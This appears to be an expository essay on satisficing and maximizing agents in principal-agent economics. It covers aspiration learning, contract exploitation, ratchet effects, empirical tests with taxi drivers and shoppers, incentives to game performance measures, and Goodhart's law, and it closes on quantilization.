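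A principal may satisfice too, and two adaptive parties can settle on an outcome that two maximizers would not. The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

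*Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) explains why satisficing players can keep cooperating. Suppose both aspire to about 3 and one tries defecting. The defector gets 4 and is happy to defect again. The other gets 0, is disappointed and becomes more likely to defect too. Once both defect, each gets 1, is disappointed and becomes more likely to cooperate again. They seem to be punishing each other for cheating, but neither has planned anything or even needs to know that there is another player.

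In this model each player's aspiration level is fixed during play but must equal the long-run average payoff it leads to. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, let the level change during play. Their players switch actions only after a payoff below the aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall, and their aspirations sometimes jump at random. If aspirations change slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

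The updating has to be slow because two players who quickly got used to a payoff of 1 would be content with it and stop looking for anything better. The result also depends on the same two players meeting repeatedly. In Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996), *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, members of a large population meet new partners every period and share an aspiration level that follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. If they react strongly enough to disappointment, some cooperate in every period, but always fewer than half.

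Napel applies similar rules to bargaining, for example between a boss and a secretary or a supervisor and a student. One player offers to split 4 either equally or 3 to 1 in their own favor. The other can reject the unequal offer, which leaves both with nothing. Two maximizing players would settle on 3 to 1, because the second player prefers 1 to 0.

Without random shocks, Napel's adaptive players always settle down eventually, but they may end in permanent disagreement, with both content to get nothing. Rare shocks and slow updating make disagreement very unlikely in the long run, because a shock to either player's aspirations can end it. In simulations with m = 0.8 and a 5% chance of a shock to each player in each period, the players split the surplus equally about 62% of the time, split it 3 to 1 about 37% of the time, and failed to agree 1.5% of the time.

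A player also did better on average by being stubborn, meaning slow to change actions after a big disappointment. But when both players were stubborn, they disagreed more often and had less to share. A principal who bargains repeatedly with such an agent can't predict the split from the agent's outside option alone.

Competition can have a similar effect to careful calculation. Bendor and colleagues point to a model by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson in which firms expand activities that make a profit, cut back those that make a loss and leave the rest alone. In effect, these firms aspire to zero profit. If they also occasionally try new things at random, the market converges to the competitive equilibrium, where they earn zero profit.

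### Contracts for agents who adapt

Few models combine adaptive behavior with hidden action. Rose and Willemain (1996) were early critics of the assumption that the principal knows the agent's preferences perfectly. In *The principal-agent problem with evolutionary learning*, they studied players who learn instead.

*Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information* (Leitner and Wall, 2021) simulates a principal who has to search for a good contract. Output is the agent's effort times a productivity factor, plus a random shock, and the agent receives a share of it. In the standard model, the principal calculates the best share at once. Here, neither party knows the distribution of the shocks or all the ways of doing the task. The principal starts with a random share, observes the outcome, looks for an action expected to give a better result, and sets the next period's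 share to encourage it.

The principal has trouble reaching the best share and staying there, which Leitner and Wall call the Sisyphus effect. The agent sometimes puts in more effort than would be optimal with full information. The principal can make this excess effort more or less likely by changing the incentives but can't directly control how large it is. So limited information doesn't always lead to slacking, though an agent who considers the least effort first might suggest that it does. But these errors come from what the two parties don't know, so they aren't evidence about agents who stop at an aspiration level.

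*Self-respecting worker in the precarious gig economy*, the 2025 revision of a paper by Bihary and colleagues, models a gig worker who demands an expected payoff of at least R. This aspiration level is an average of all past pay net of effort costs, with more weight on recent payoffs, and it can't fall below zero. R follows the updating rule above in continuous time, with a sensitivity parameter κ in place of 1 − m, so a worker with a high κ forgets the past quickly.

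While the worker has no contract, R falls at the rate κR. If κ is 0.1 per week, R halves in about seven weeks. While the worker is employed, the principal offers an expected payoff of exactly R, so R doesn't change on average and moves only if pay is uncertain. The principal can make pay uncertain by giving the worker a share of output, which is noisy, and adjusting the fixed pay to keep the expected payoff at R.

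Bihary and colleagues first suppose that the principal can observe and prescribe effort. The worker's effort cost is αa²/2, so the best effort is a = 1/α and the surplus is 1/(2α). If α is 0.1, the surplus is 5, and a worker who demands 2 leaves the principal with 3. The principal gives the worker as large a share of output as the model allows, which can exceed 100%. In standard theory, the principal would have no reason to link pay to output here, since both parties are risk-neutral and effort needs no incentive.

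The principal can treat good and bad luck differently. Bad luck lowers the worker's demand, and the principal pays less from then on. Good luck raises the demand, but if it rises past a certain threshold, the principal stops offering acceptable contracts until it comes down again. Once the demand reaches zero, the principal switches to a low fixed wage, and the demand never recovers because pay no longer fluctuates. The worker ends up employed on terms that a worker with no aspirations would have accepted at the start.

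If effort is hidden, the principal can't take this last step. A worker with a share s of output chooses effort s/α, so a worker on a fixed wage would do nothing. The share has to stay positive, so pay keeps fluctuating and the demand occasionally rises from zero again. Hidden action therefore gives the worker some protection that perfect monitoring would remove.

The principal's long-run profit is highest when κ, the worker's sensitivity to recent pay, is moderate. If κ is very low, the worker's demands hardly respond to anything the principal does, and if it is very high, they swing too widely for the principal to control. Up to a point, a higher κ raises the principal's profit and lowers the worker's average standard of living.

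All this assumes that the principal can see R and knows the worker will stick to the rule, and that the worker has no savings. The aspiration level determines only whether the worker takes the job. Once hired, the worker chooses effort by ordinary maximization, so the model has nothing corresponding to the search order.

### A learner who remembers too much

Computer scientists have studied a different kind of adaptive agent, the no-regret learner, whose average payoff over many rounds comes close to what it would have earned by always taking the best single action. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) show in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* that a principal can still exploit one common type, the mean-based learner, which adds up what each action would have earned so far and rarely chooses one whose total has fallen behind.

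In their example, the agent has three actions that cost 0, 1/6 and 1/2 and succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. A success is worth 1 to the principal. With an unchanging contract, the principal can earn at most 1/3 per round, for example by paying 2/3 for each success so that the agent takes the most expensive action.

The principal can do better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second. When the pay stops, the two productive actions have equal total payoffs, and doing nothing has a total of zero. The more expensive action's total then falls by 1/2 per round, so the agent abandons it almost at once. The cheaper action's total falls by only 1/6 per round and stays above zero until the final round, so the agent keeps producing a success every other round for no pay. The principal's average payoff rises to 5/12, and the agent's total payoff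 is about zero.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent drops from action to action after the pay stops. They prove that if the project can only succeed or fail, no other sequence of contracts does better against a mean-based learner. In some problems, it leaves both parties better off than the best fixed contract.

But the principal has to know when the relationship will end, and loses most of the advantage if the end date is uncertain enough. The strategy also fails against learners with no swap regret, who check, for each action they have used, whether a different action would have done better on the occasions when they chose it. Against these learners, the principal can do no better than repeat the best fixed contract.

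An agent with adaptive aspirations would react differently to the same trick. Suppose it has been taking the most expensive action, is used to a payoff of 1/6 per round and then gets −1/2. It is disappointed at once, whereas the mean-based learner still has good results from half of its rounds to offset the new losses. But the disappointment fades as the aspiration level falls. With equal weights on the old aspiration level and the latest payoff, the shortfall is 2/3 in the first unpaid round, 1/3 in the second and 1/6 in the third. If the agent's chance of switching is half the shortfall, there is about a 47% chance that it never switches and keeps working at full effort without pay.

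The free-fall contract exploits an agent that remembers past high payoffs for too long, whereas an adaptive satisficer is vulnerable because it forgets them. A floor under the aspiration level, like the one in the gig-work model, removes the satisficer's vulnerability. If the level can't fall below zero, the shortfall is always at least 1/2, and the agent has at least a one-in-four chance of switching in every unpaid round.

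The principal might also be unable to commit to a contract in advance. For this case, *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* reduces the repeated problem to a single round in which the agent chooses a nearly optimal action. The principal's guaranteed payoff then falls short of the standard benchmark by an amount that grows with the square root of the agent's average regret. The contracts that Bacchiocchi and colleagues designed for imprecise agents have a similar shortfall.

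### The ratchet effect

Principals have aspirations too, and often write them down as targets. A sales manager whose team beats this year's target is likely to raise next year's. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is Soviet planning, where a factory that exceeded its plan could expect a more demanding one, so its managers had good reason not to exceed it by much.

Under the updating rule, this reason can be strong enough to remove the incentive entirely. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above the target, and the principal sets each new target by the same weighted average as before, with output in place of the payoff. One more unit today earns b, but it also raises the next target by 1 − m, the one after that by m(1 − m), and so on. These increases add up to 1, so they reduce later bonuses by b in total. An agent who cares as much about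 the future as about the present therefore gains nothing from the extra unit.

An agent who values next period's money at a fraction d of this period's behaves as if the bonus were only

b × (1 − d)/(1 − dm).

With d = 0.9 and equal weights, a bonus of 10 works like a bonus of 1.8. If the principal adjusts the target more slowly, with m = 0.9, the same bonus works like one of 5.3. Holding back in this way is the reverse of gaming because it makes measured performance look worse than it could be.

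The agent has to look ahead to behave like this. Agents who take the first satisfactory action don't consider next year's target, and a rising target can at first make them work harder. In the effort example, suppose the bonus is 8, the fee starts at zero, and the principal adds 0.5 to the fee after every success. An agent with a fixed aspiration level of 1 starts by shirking. After two successes the fee is 1, shirking is no longer satisfactory, and the agent works. After two more successes the fee is 2, no action is satisfactory, and the agent leaves.

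A maximizing agent would work if the fee were fixed, but one who foresees the increases shirks to keep future fees down. If the agent expects to stay for ten more periods, each success adds 5 to future fees, which reduces the value of the bonus from 8 to 3. Shirking is then worth 0.6 and working −0.2, before the current fee. The satisficing agent also shirks at first, but rising fees make it work and then quit.

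A principal can avoid the problem by promising not to raise the target, if the agent believes the promise. The principal can also base each agent's target on the results of comparable agents, as in Cyert and March's rule but with no weight on the agent's own results. Extra output then doesn't affect the agent's own future target, but it raises everyone else's, which gives colleagues a reason to discourage anyone who works too hard.

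## How can a satisficing agent be told apart from a maximizing one?

A worker who stops on reaching a target looks like a satisficing agent, but the ratchet effect gives a maximizing agent a reason to stop there too. It isn't the only one. Suppose a courier earns $20 an hour in commission and goes home every day after making $160. The courier may regard $160 as good enough and never consider staying longer. But there are at least three other explanations:

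- The company may pay no commission beyond $160, so even a maximizing courier would go home.
- The ninth hour may be so tiring that $20 doesn't make up for it. Someone who is searching for a good option faces a similar cost for each further look.
- The courier may be loss-averse around a reference point of $160. Suppose each dollar short of $160 counts double, and each of the later hours is tiring enough to cost the courier $30. Below $160, an hour's pay feels like $40 and is worth the effort. Above $160, it feels like $20 and isn't.

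Telling a satisficing agent from a maximizing one is what economists call an identification problem, because the same behavior fits several explanations. To separate them, a researcher has to change something and see how the agent responds.

| Why the agent stops | Pay above the target rises | Base pay rises | Order of options changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Still stops | Stops sooner, until the aspiration level adapts | May choose differently |
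| Pay is flat above the target | Continues if the extra pay covers the effort | No change | No change |
| Effort or search is costly | Continues if the extra pay covers the cost | Little or no change | May choose differently if looking is costly |
| Loss aversion | Continues only if the rise is large enough | Stops sooner, unless the reference point rises too | No change |

Only a large raise can distinguish the satisficing courier from the loss-averse one. A raise to $25 an hour for work after the first $160 in earnings wouldn't keep the loss-averse courier at work, but a raise to $35 would. Neither raise would keep the satisficing courier at work unless news of it increased the aspiration level.

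Changing base pay doesn't reliably distinguish a satisficing courier from a loss-averse one. If the company adds $40 a day, a satisficing courier who counts it toward the $160 target goes home after six hours. A loss-averse courier does the same if the reference point stays at $160. But the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that the reference point is what a person expects to earn. In that case, the loss-averse courier's reference point rises to $200, and the courier works eight hours again.

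The order of options affects the choices of both a satisficing agent and an optimal searcher, but their thresholds change differently. An optimal searcher's threshold falls when search costs rise, but in the standard model it doesn't depend on the number of options.

### Watching people search

Final choices alone can't distinguish a satisficing agent from a maximizing one. If the search order can change between choices, satisficing is consistent with any set of choices, because the agent might have found every option good enough and taken the first one it saw. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore proposed recording provisional choices, the options a person would pick if they had to stop at each moment of the search. A satisficing agent should switch only to better options and stop searching once its current one is above a threshold.

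Caplin and colleagues tested this with 76 students. Each option was a dollar amount, written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students saw 10, 20 or 40 options at a time and could change their selection whenever they liked. Their pay depended on which option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had good reason to switch as soon as they found a better one.

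For 68 of the 76 students, the switches fit a one-at-a-time search much better than random choices would. With simple sums, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for 10 options and $15.54 for 40. With complex sums, it was $6.36 for 10 options and $10.84 for 40. The rule "continue below the threshold and stop above it" fit about 86% of decisions with simple sums and 78% with complex ones, compared with 50% by chance. Students who found a good option early also stopped early, which is evidence against their having searched for a fixed time. About half searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and these students were more likely to miss the best option when it was far down.

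Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which students looked at every option and erred only by miscalculating. It predicted that they would miss the best option 44% of the time in the hardest condition, but they actually missed it 81% of the time.

Optimal search is a more serious rival. It correctly predicts a lower threshold for complex sums, which take more effort to work out, but it doesn't predict the higher threshold for longer lists. It also implies that the threshold should fall during the two minutes, because a later find is less likely to count, but the data showed no such fall. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking further through a large selection helps people learn what is available.

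Other studies of search give mixed results. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues tracked people's eyes in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011) and found that they stopped searching according to a rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe used eye tracking to study choices among instant noodles in *A Satisficing Choice Model* (2012). A satisficing model predicted these choices much better than a utility model, although people who found a satisfactory product went on to check it before deciding.

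Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, lists two predictions of satisficing that researchers can test when they can see which options a person looked at. Unless the person looked at everything, they should choose the last option they viewed, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether they keep searching. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, found evidence against both in real online shopping. Shoppers went back to earlier options in ways that sequential search doesn't explain, and the prices they had seen didn't affect whether they kept looking. The data better fit a model in which shoppers decide in advance how many options to check.

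### Taxi drivers and daily targets

The best-known test of income targets involves New York taxi drivers. A driver who leases a cab pays a fixed fee, usually for a 12-hour shift, keeps all the fares and can go home at any time. Each extra fare therefore still adds to the driver's earnings above any target.

A driver with a fixed daily earnings target works less on days when hourly earnings are higher. If hourly earnings rise by 1%, the driver reaches the target with about 1% fewer hours, an elasticity of −1. A maximizing driver with no reference point would work more on those days, so the elasticity would be positive.

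Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found significantly negative elasticities in two of three samples, the largest of which had 1,044 shifts. Because hourly earnings are income divided by hours, a record that overstates a driver's hours also understates hourly earnings, which makes the elasticity look more negative than it is. Camerer and colleagues corrected for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. In the two larger samples, the corrected estimates ranged from about −0.9 to −1.3.

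Farber, in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, instead studied whether drivers stopped working after each trip. The hours they had worked so far strongly predicted stopping, while the income they had earned predicted it weakly at best. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng (2011) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that drivers might have targets for both income and hours.

Electronic trip records later provided far more data. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) analyzed about 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers between 2009 and 2013. With a similar correction based on other drivers' earnings, the elasticity was 0.59. It was higher for night shifts (0.63) than for day shifts (0.37), perhaps because day drivers have to hand over the cab at a set time.

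Loss aversion could still matter on some days, because it predicts target behavior only when earnings are close to what the driver expected. In Farber's model, the driver stops exactly at the target if the log of hourly earnings differs from its expected value by an amount between

−ln(1 + α)/(1 + ν) and −ln(1 − α)/(1 + ν).

Here α measures loss aversion, and 1/ν is the elasticity the driver would have without it. If that elasticity is 0.5 and a dollar below the target counts 1.5 times as much as a dollar above it (α = 0.2), the range runs from about 6% below expected earnings to 8% above. (Farber reports a range twice as wide, which corresponds to an elasticity of 2 in this formula.)

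On about nine days in ten, average hourly earnings were within 7% of what Farber's model predicted for that day, so drivers should often have stopped at their income target. But even on the half of days closest to the prediction, the elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly earnings was 0.38, so drivers tended to work longer when they earned more per hour. This is also evidence against the hypothesis that drivers satisfice with a fixed income target, since their elasticity would then be −1 on every day they reach it.

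Farber also tested the popular idea that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early. Hourly earnings were no higher in the rain, because slower traffic canceled out the extra demand. There were still about 7% fewer taxis on the road, probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

Drivers may nevertheless satisfice in other ways. Artinger and colleagues describe their 2020 study, which tested how well two utility models and four satisficing rules predicted when shifts end. For the vast majority of drivers, the best predictor was a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or at a fixed income. A fixed-hours rule fits Farber's earlier finding that hours predict stopping, but a maximizing driver who tires quickly after nine hours would behave in nearly the same way. The trip records are strong evidence against income targets as the general pattern, but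 they don't show that drivers calculate the best time to stop.

### Used-car prices

Market-wide data wouldn't have shown that the used-car dealers described earlier cut their prices on a fixed schedule. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that an equilibrium model by the economist Hal Varian, in which sellers maximize profit, matched the average price and the spread of prices in the online market. But unlike Simon's procedure, it didn't predict how a dealer would change the price of a particular car over time.

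A maximizing dealer might also cut prices over time, since each week without a sale suggests that the car is too expensive. But that dealer should also respond to other evidence, such as the number of inquiries, instead of waiting for a set date. The cost of changing a price could explain some of the waiting, but not why the waiting time is fixed in advance.

### Asking people what would satisfy them

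Researchers can also ask people for their aspiration levels directly, as the economist Werner Güth and several co-authors have done in experiments. In *Satisficing in sales competition* (Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues, 2009), 128 students acted as sellers in two-seller markets where demand could be weak, medium or strong. For each level of demand, they chose how much to sell, predicted their rival's sales and stated a profit that would satisfy them.

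With medium demand, the price was 24 minus the two sellers' total sales. A seller who expected the rival to sell 8 could earn the most, 64, by also selling 8. Selling 5 would earn 55, which would satisfy a seller who aspired to 50. Berninghaus and colleagues counted both choices as satisficing and treated maximizing as a special case of satisficing.

In the first 12 rounds, the software made sellers revise any plan that didn't meet their own aspirations. About two-thirds of these revisions changed the aspiration level, and only about a sixth changed the seller's own sales. This is a problem for a principal who uses a fee to make shirking unsatisfactory, because the agent may lower its aspiration level instead of considering another action.

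In the next 12 rounds, sellers could ignore the software's warnings. More than 60% still chose plans that met all their aspirations in each round, while only about 3% of choices were optimal given what the seller expected. Most satisficing sellers aspired to less profit than they expected to make. Half the time their pay depended on reaching the stated aspiration, which gave them some reason to set it low.

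Asking people about their aspirations can also change their behavior. *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments* (Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 298 students made investments that affected their chance of winning €14 instead of €4. About half first had to state what chance of winning would satisfy them if the investment paid off, and what chance would satisfy them if it failed. Around 80% of their choices met both aspirations. But their choices fell short of the best possible chance of winning by about 14 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 8 for students who weren't asked.

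The same experiment shows how flat pay can make people look like maximizers. In a few tasks, the safe asset paid nothing. Few students found the optimal investment when there was only one, but most chose an optimal one when a whole range was equally good.

### Redescribing satisficers as maximizers

A defender of standard theory can reply that every satisficing agent is really a maximizing agent with suitable costs. On this view, the student who stops at a $10 option must have thought working out another sum wasn't worth the effort. For any one stopping point, some cost makes it optimal, so a single observation can't refute this reply.

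The reply can be tested by estimating the cost in one situation and using it to predict behavior in another. Caplin and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which only the final choice counted. With simple sums, the threshold was about $10 for 10 options and $16 for 40. The values came from an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4. Under the optimal-search formula given earlier, these thresholds imply that looking at one more sum cost a student about 32 cents with 10 options and about 6 cents with 40, although the sums were equally hard. If the cost has to be estimated again for every list, the theory can't predict behavior on a new one.

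Satisficing has the same weakness if a researcher can choose a new aspiration level after every observation. Under either theory, the researcher has to specify in advance how the thresholds change.

Adding a flat fee would be a sharper test. In the effort example with a bonus of 8, the satisficing agent shirks without a fee and works with a fee of 1, although working is worth 1.2 more than shirking in both cases. A maximizing agent with a hidden cost of working would shirk without the fee only if that cost were at least 1.2, and would work with the fee only if it were at most 1.2, so no fixed cost other than exactly 1.2 can explain both choices. None of the researchers above ran this test.

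### The effect of experience

Income targets seem to fade as drivers gain experience. Camerer and colleagues found elasticities of about −1 among inexperienced drivers, significantly lower than among experienced drivers in two of the three samples. In Farber's data, new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to work more on good days. Artinger and colleagues report that people who can practice a search problem also come close to the optimal stopping rule.

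But agents can also keep using thresholds as they gain experience. The students choosing among sums didn't get better over several dozen rounds. In the sales experiment, the share of satisficing sellers stayed fairly constant, and optimal choices remained rare. Used-car dealers use their pricing rule professionally. Stopping at a threshold probably lasts longest where agents can't easily see what they missed. A driver can compare a good night with a bad one, but a dealer never finds out what a car would have sold for at a different price.

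## Do satisficing models predict less gaming than maximizing models?

The main reason to expect satisficing agents to game less than maximizing agents is that an agent who stops at the first good-enough option may never discover that gaming has a higher payoff. But this applies only if honest work is good enough for the agent and is the option the agent considers first. Otherwise a satisficing agent games as readily as a maximizing agent, and sometimes games when a maximizing agent wouldn't.

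### Adding a way to cheat

Suppose the agent in the effort example, who faces a bonus of 8 and a fee of 1, can also fake the project's results. Faking costs the agent 1 and makes the record show a success 95% of the time, but produces nothing of value for the principal.

| Action | Cost | Chance of a recorded success | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Work | 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
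| Work hard | 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Game | 1 | 0.95 | 5.6 |

A maximizing agent games because gaming yields about three times the payoff of the best honest action. A satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 1 that considers actions in the table's order, with the honest ones first, rejects shirking, chooses working and stops before considering gaming. If the same agent considers actions in order of increasing cost, gaming comes right after shirking, so the agent games. With an aspiration level of 2, no honest action is satisfactory, so the agent games in either order.

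A satisficing agent therefore avoids gaming, where a maximizing agent wouldn't, under these conditions:

- At least one honest action reaches the aspiration level.
- The agent considers that action before it considers gaming.
- The aspiration level doesn't later rise above what honest work can pay.

No published model appears to state these conditions. They are an inference from adding a gaming action to Simon's procedure.

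The first condition limits the fee the principal can charge. Without the option to fake, the agent who considers honest actions first would refuse a contract with a fee above 1.8, and the principal would notice. With that option, the agent accepts a higher fee, up to 5.6, and games. The share of recorded successes then rises from 60% to 95%, so the principal may well conclude that the higher fee worked.

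Most models of gaming exclude the second condition because they assume that the agent already knows how to game. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, a worker has two tasks and doesn't know which one affects the performance measure more. A worker who neglects one task without being caught learns which task matters more for the measure, and can shirk more safely from then on. The firm can discourage such experiments by replacing the measure at random times, which makes the worker's knowledge obsolete.

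The worker in this model maximizes, and so experiments whenever the knowledge is worth the risk. A satisficing worker who is content with the pay from honest work has no reason to experiment, but might still discover a weakness in the measure by accident. Li and colleagues also consider accidental learning, and find that the firm may then do better to keep each measure for a fixed time before replacing it.

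A dissatisfied agent, by contrast, keeps trying other actions. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a rule under which the agent repeats its best action if that action's average reward is above the aspiration level, and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 2 follows this rule and can tell what each action pays on average. It has about a 94% chance of trying gaming within ten periods, and then has no reason to stop. If the aspiration level moves with experience, a single lucky success from honest work can raise it enough to start this search. The level then stays high because the agent gets used to what gaming pays.

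Satisficing agents can also game more than maximizing ones. Suppose the principal introduces audits, and the expected fine for faking is 4. Gaming is now worth 1.6 and working is worth 1.8, so a maximizing agent works. A satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 1 who first considers the actions that take the least effort still games, because 1.6 is good enough. To stop this agent, the expected fine has to be more than 4.6, so that gaming is worth less than the aspiration level.

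An agent may also judge what is good enough by rank instead of by payoff. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024), a study of how games between satisficing players settle, starts from the observation that people often choose something "among the best". In the example without fines, an agent who takes either of the two best-paying actions might game or work. But if a second way to fake the results paid nearly as well as the first, the top two actions would both be gaming.

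### How often and how far

In many jobs the agent can choose both whether to game and how much. Suppose a salesperson earns $10 for each recorded sale and has made 100 real sales. Adding x fake sales costs the salesperson x²/4 dollars in effort and risk, since each fake is harder to hide than the last.

A maximizing salesperson keeps adding fakes until the next one would cost as much as it pays, which happens at 20. A satisficing salesperson who wants to clear $1,050 and considers small amounts first stops at 6. Both game the record, but the maximizer inflates it by 20% and the satisficer by 6%.

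The two salespeople also respond differently to stronger incentives. If the company doubles the commission to $20, the maximizing salesperson fakes 40 sales, while the satisficing one fakes none because the real sales already bring in $2,000. That may change once the satisficing salesperson's aspiration level rises.

How often agents game and how far they go are separate questions. If most of a sales team falls slightly short of what they consider good pay, satisficing could make gaming very common but keep each case small. This matters if the harm grows faster than the distortion. A few fake sales might go unnoticed, while thousands could lead the company to build a factory it doesn't need. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related, more general point that a measure may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization but fail under strong optimization, which can lead into a very different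 domain.

However, the prediction of small distortions depends on the search order. With the $10 commission, any number of fakes from 6 to 34 gives the satisficing salesperson at least $1,050. A satisficing salesperson who thought of faking 34 sales first would do that, and would cheat more than the maximizing salesperson. People probably usually consider small lies before big ones, but the definition of satisficing doesn't require it.

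### Bunching just above the target

If agents game only as much as they need to, results should cluster just above a target, with few just below it. In the sales example, suppose salespeople make different numbers of real sales and all want to earn at least $1,050 after the cost of cheating. Those who make 105 or more real sales report them honestly, and those who fall a little short fake just enough sales to reach $1,050 after that cost.

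But maximizing agents also bunch at a target if their pay jumps there. *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) models an executive who gets a bonus of 10 if the firm's reported earnings are at least as high as last year's, plus 1 for each unit of earnings. True earnings vary from year to year with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and last year's reported earnings were 0. The executive can add M to this year's report, but this takes e^M − 1 from next year's.

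Covering a shortfall of 2 costs 6.4 next year, which is worth it for a bonus of 10. Covering a shortfall of 3 would cost 19, so the executive gives up on this year's bonus and reports lower earnings than the true ones, to move some profit into next year and lower next year's target. Accountants call this "taking a big bath". If earnings are slightly above the target, the executive holds some back for the same reasons. Few reported earnings therefore fall just below the target, and many fall just above it.

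In practice, the executive may not know the exact true earnings when deciding what to report. Degeorge and colleagues simulated this case with 20,000 draws. The gap became a dip because some executives fell short by accident, and the pile moved to the right because executives aimed a little above the target to be safe.

The threshold can lead an executive to game results even if it isn't in the written contract and few of the people judging the executive care about it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the board is the type that fires executives for a small loss 40% of the time. The overall risk of being fired is only 10%, but that may be enough to make the executive hide the loss.

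Bunching at a bonus threshold is therefore weak evidence of satisficing. Results further from the target would be more informative, though this too is an inference. A satisficing agent that doesn't look ahead has no reason to hold back earnings when slightly above the target, or to make a bad year look worse. After a very bad year, it would either lower its aspiration level or look for a bigger way to cheat.

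A pay schedule without jumps would allow a better test. A maximizing agent on a constant commission rate has no reason to stop at any particular number, whereas a satisficing agent's income would still bunch at its aspiration level. A loss-averse agent's income could bunch there too, so researchers would also need the large pay rise described in the previous section to distinguish the two.

### Whether thresholds cause the cheating

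In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen blames the thresholds themselves. He describes a manufacturer whose managers were struggling to reach their bonus targets one September. They announced a 10% price rise from January 2 so that customers would order early. In November, when it was clear they would miss the targets anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Degeorge and colleagues' model predicts both responses, the first for small shortfalls and the second for large ones.

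A satisficing agent always has a threshold, its aspiration level, so Jensen's argument seems to apply to it especially strongly. An agent comfortably above that level gains nothing by its own standards from cheating, but one just below it has a strong reason to cheat, most of all when honest work would not be enough to reach it.

Jensen proposes purely linear pay, with no jumps or kinks, and argues that it gives managers no incentive to game. The argument holds for moving profits between years. If each dollar of profit earns the manager the same amount in either year, moving it gains nothing and usually has some downside. But linear pay doesn't remove the incentive to invent results. The maximizing salesperson above earns a constant commission and still fakes 20 sales.

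Linear pay would not remove the satisficing agent's threshold either, because the threshold is the agent's own aspiration level, not a term of the contract. The salesperson who is $50 short of satisfactory pay fakes 6 sales under the same constant commission. A principal could remove this reason to cheat by paying enough that honest work meets the threshold, but in the effort example, generous pay can let a shirking agent meet it too.

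Pay thresholds can also serve a good purpose. Kőszegi gives an example, based on Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk, in which an agent who works hard is equally likely to produce low, medium or high output, while one who shirks never produces high output. High output is therefore much better evidence of effort than medium output. But if the agent is loss-averse, the cheapest contract pays the same bonus for both, because two pay levels are enough to motivate effort and the agent dislikes uncertain pay. Switching this agent to linear pay would reduce some kinds of gaming but make effort more expensive to motivate.

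### Whether weaker optimization prevents it

A more general argument that agents who don't maximize should game less comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If this happens because agents optimize the measure too hard, an agent who stops early should cause less of the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how much a high score reflects real performance depends on how often the measure is very wrong. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean reflects real performance, however high the score is. But if very large errors are much more common than very large real achievements, the highest scores are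 almost entirely error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the goal to be related to the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, as it is when gaming takes time away from real work. This relationship doesn't change the nature of the effect if large values of both are rare enough. The paper also gives an example in which large discrepancies are common and over-optimization occurs.

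*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the same effect geometrically. At first, a system that improves its measured reward usually improves the true reward too. Eventually it reaches the edge of what is feasible and can only continue along that edge. If the measured and true rewards point in sufficiently different directions, continuing along the edge lowers the true reward. More optimization makes this decline more likely, but not certain.

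These results support stopping early if an agent has to push the measure to an extreme before it reaches a harmful action. The agent in the effort example doesn't have to. Gaming produces a recorded success 95% of the time, barely more than the 90% from hard work, and the agent is drawn to it because it takes little effort. Stopping early therefore protects the principal from far-fetched ways of gaming, but not from ordinary ones such as entering a false number.

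The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule called quantilization, described in *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agent starts from a base distribution, such as how often people take each action, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top share q. It therefore never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the action occurs in the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of copying the base distribution.

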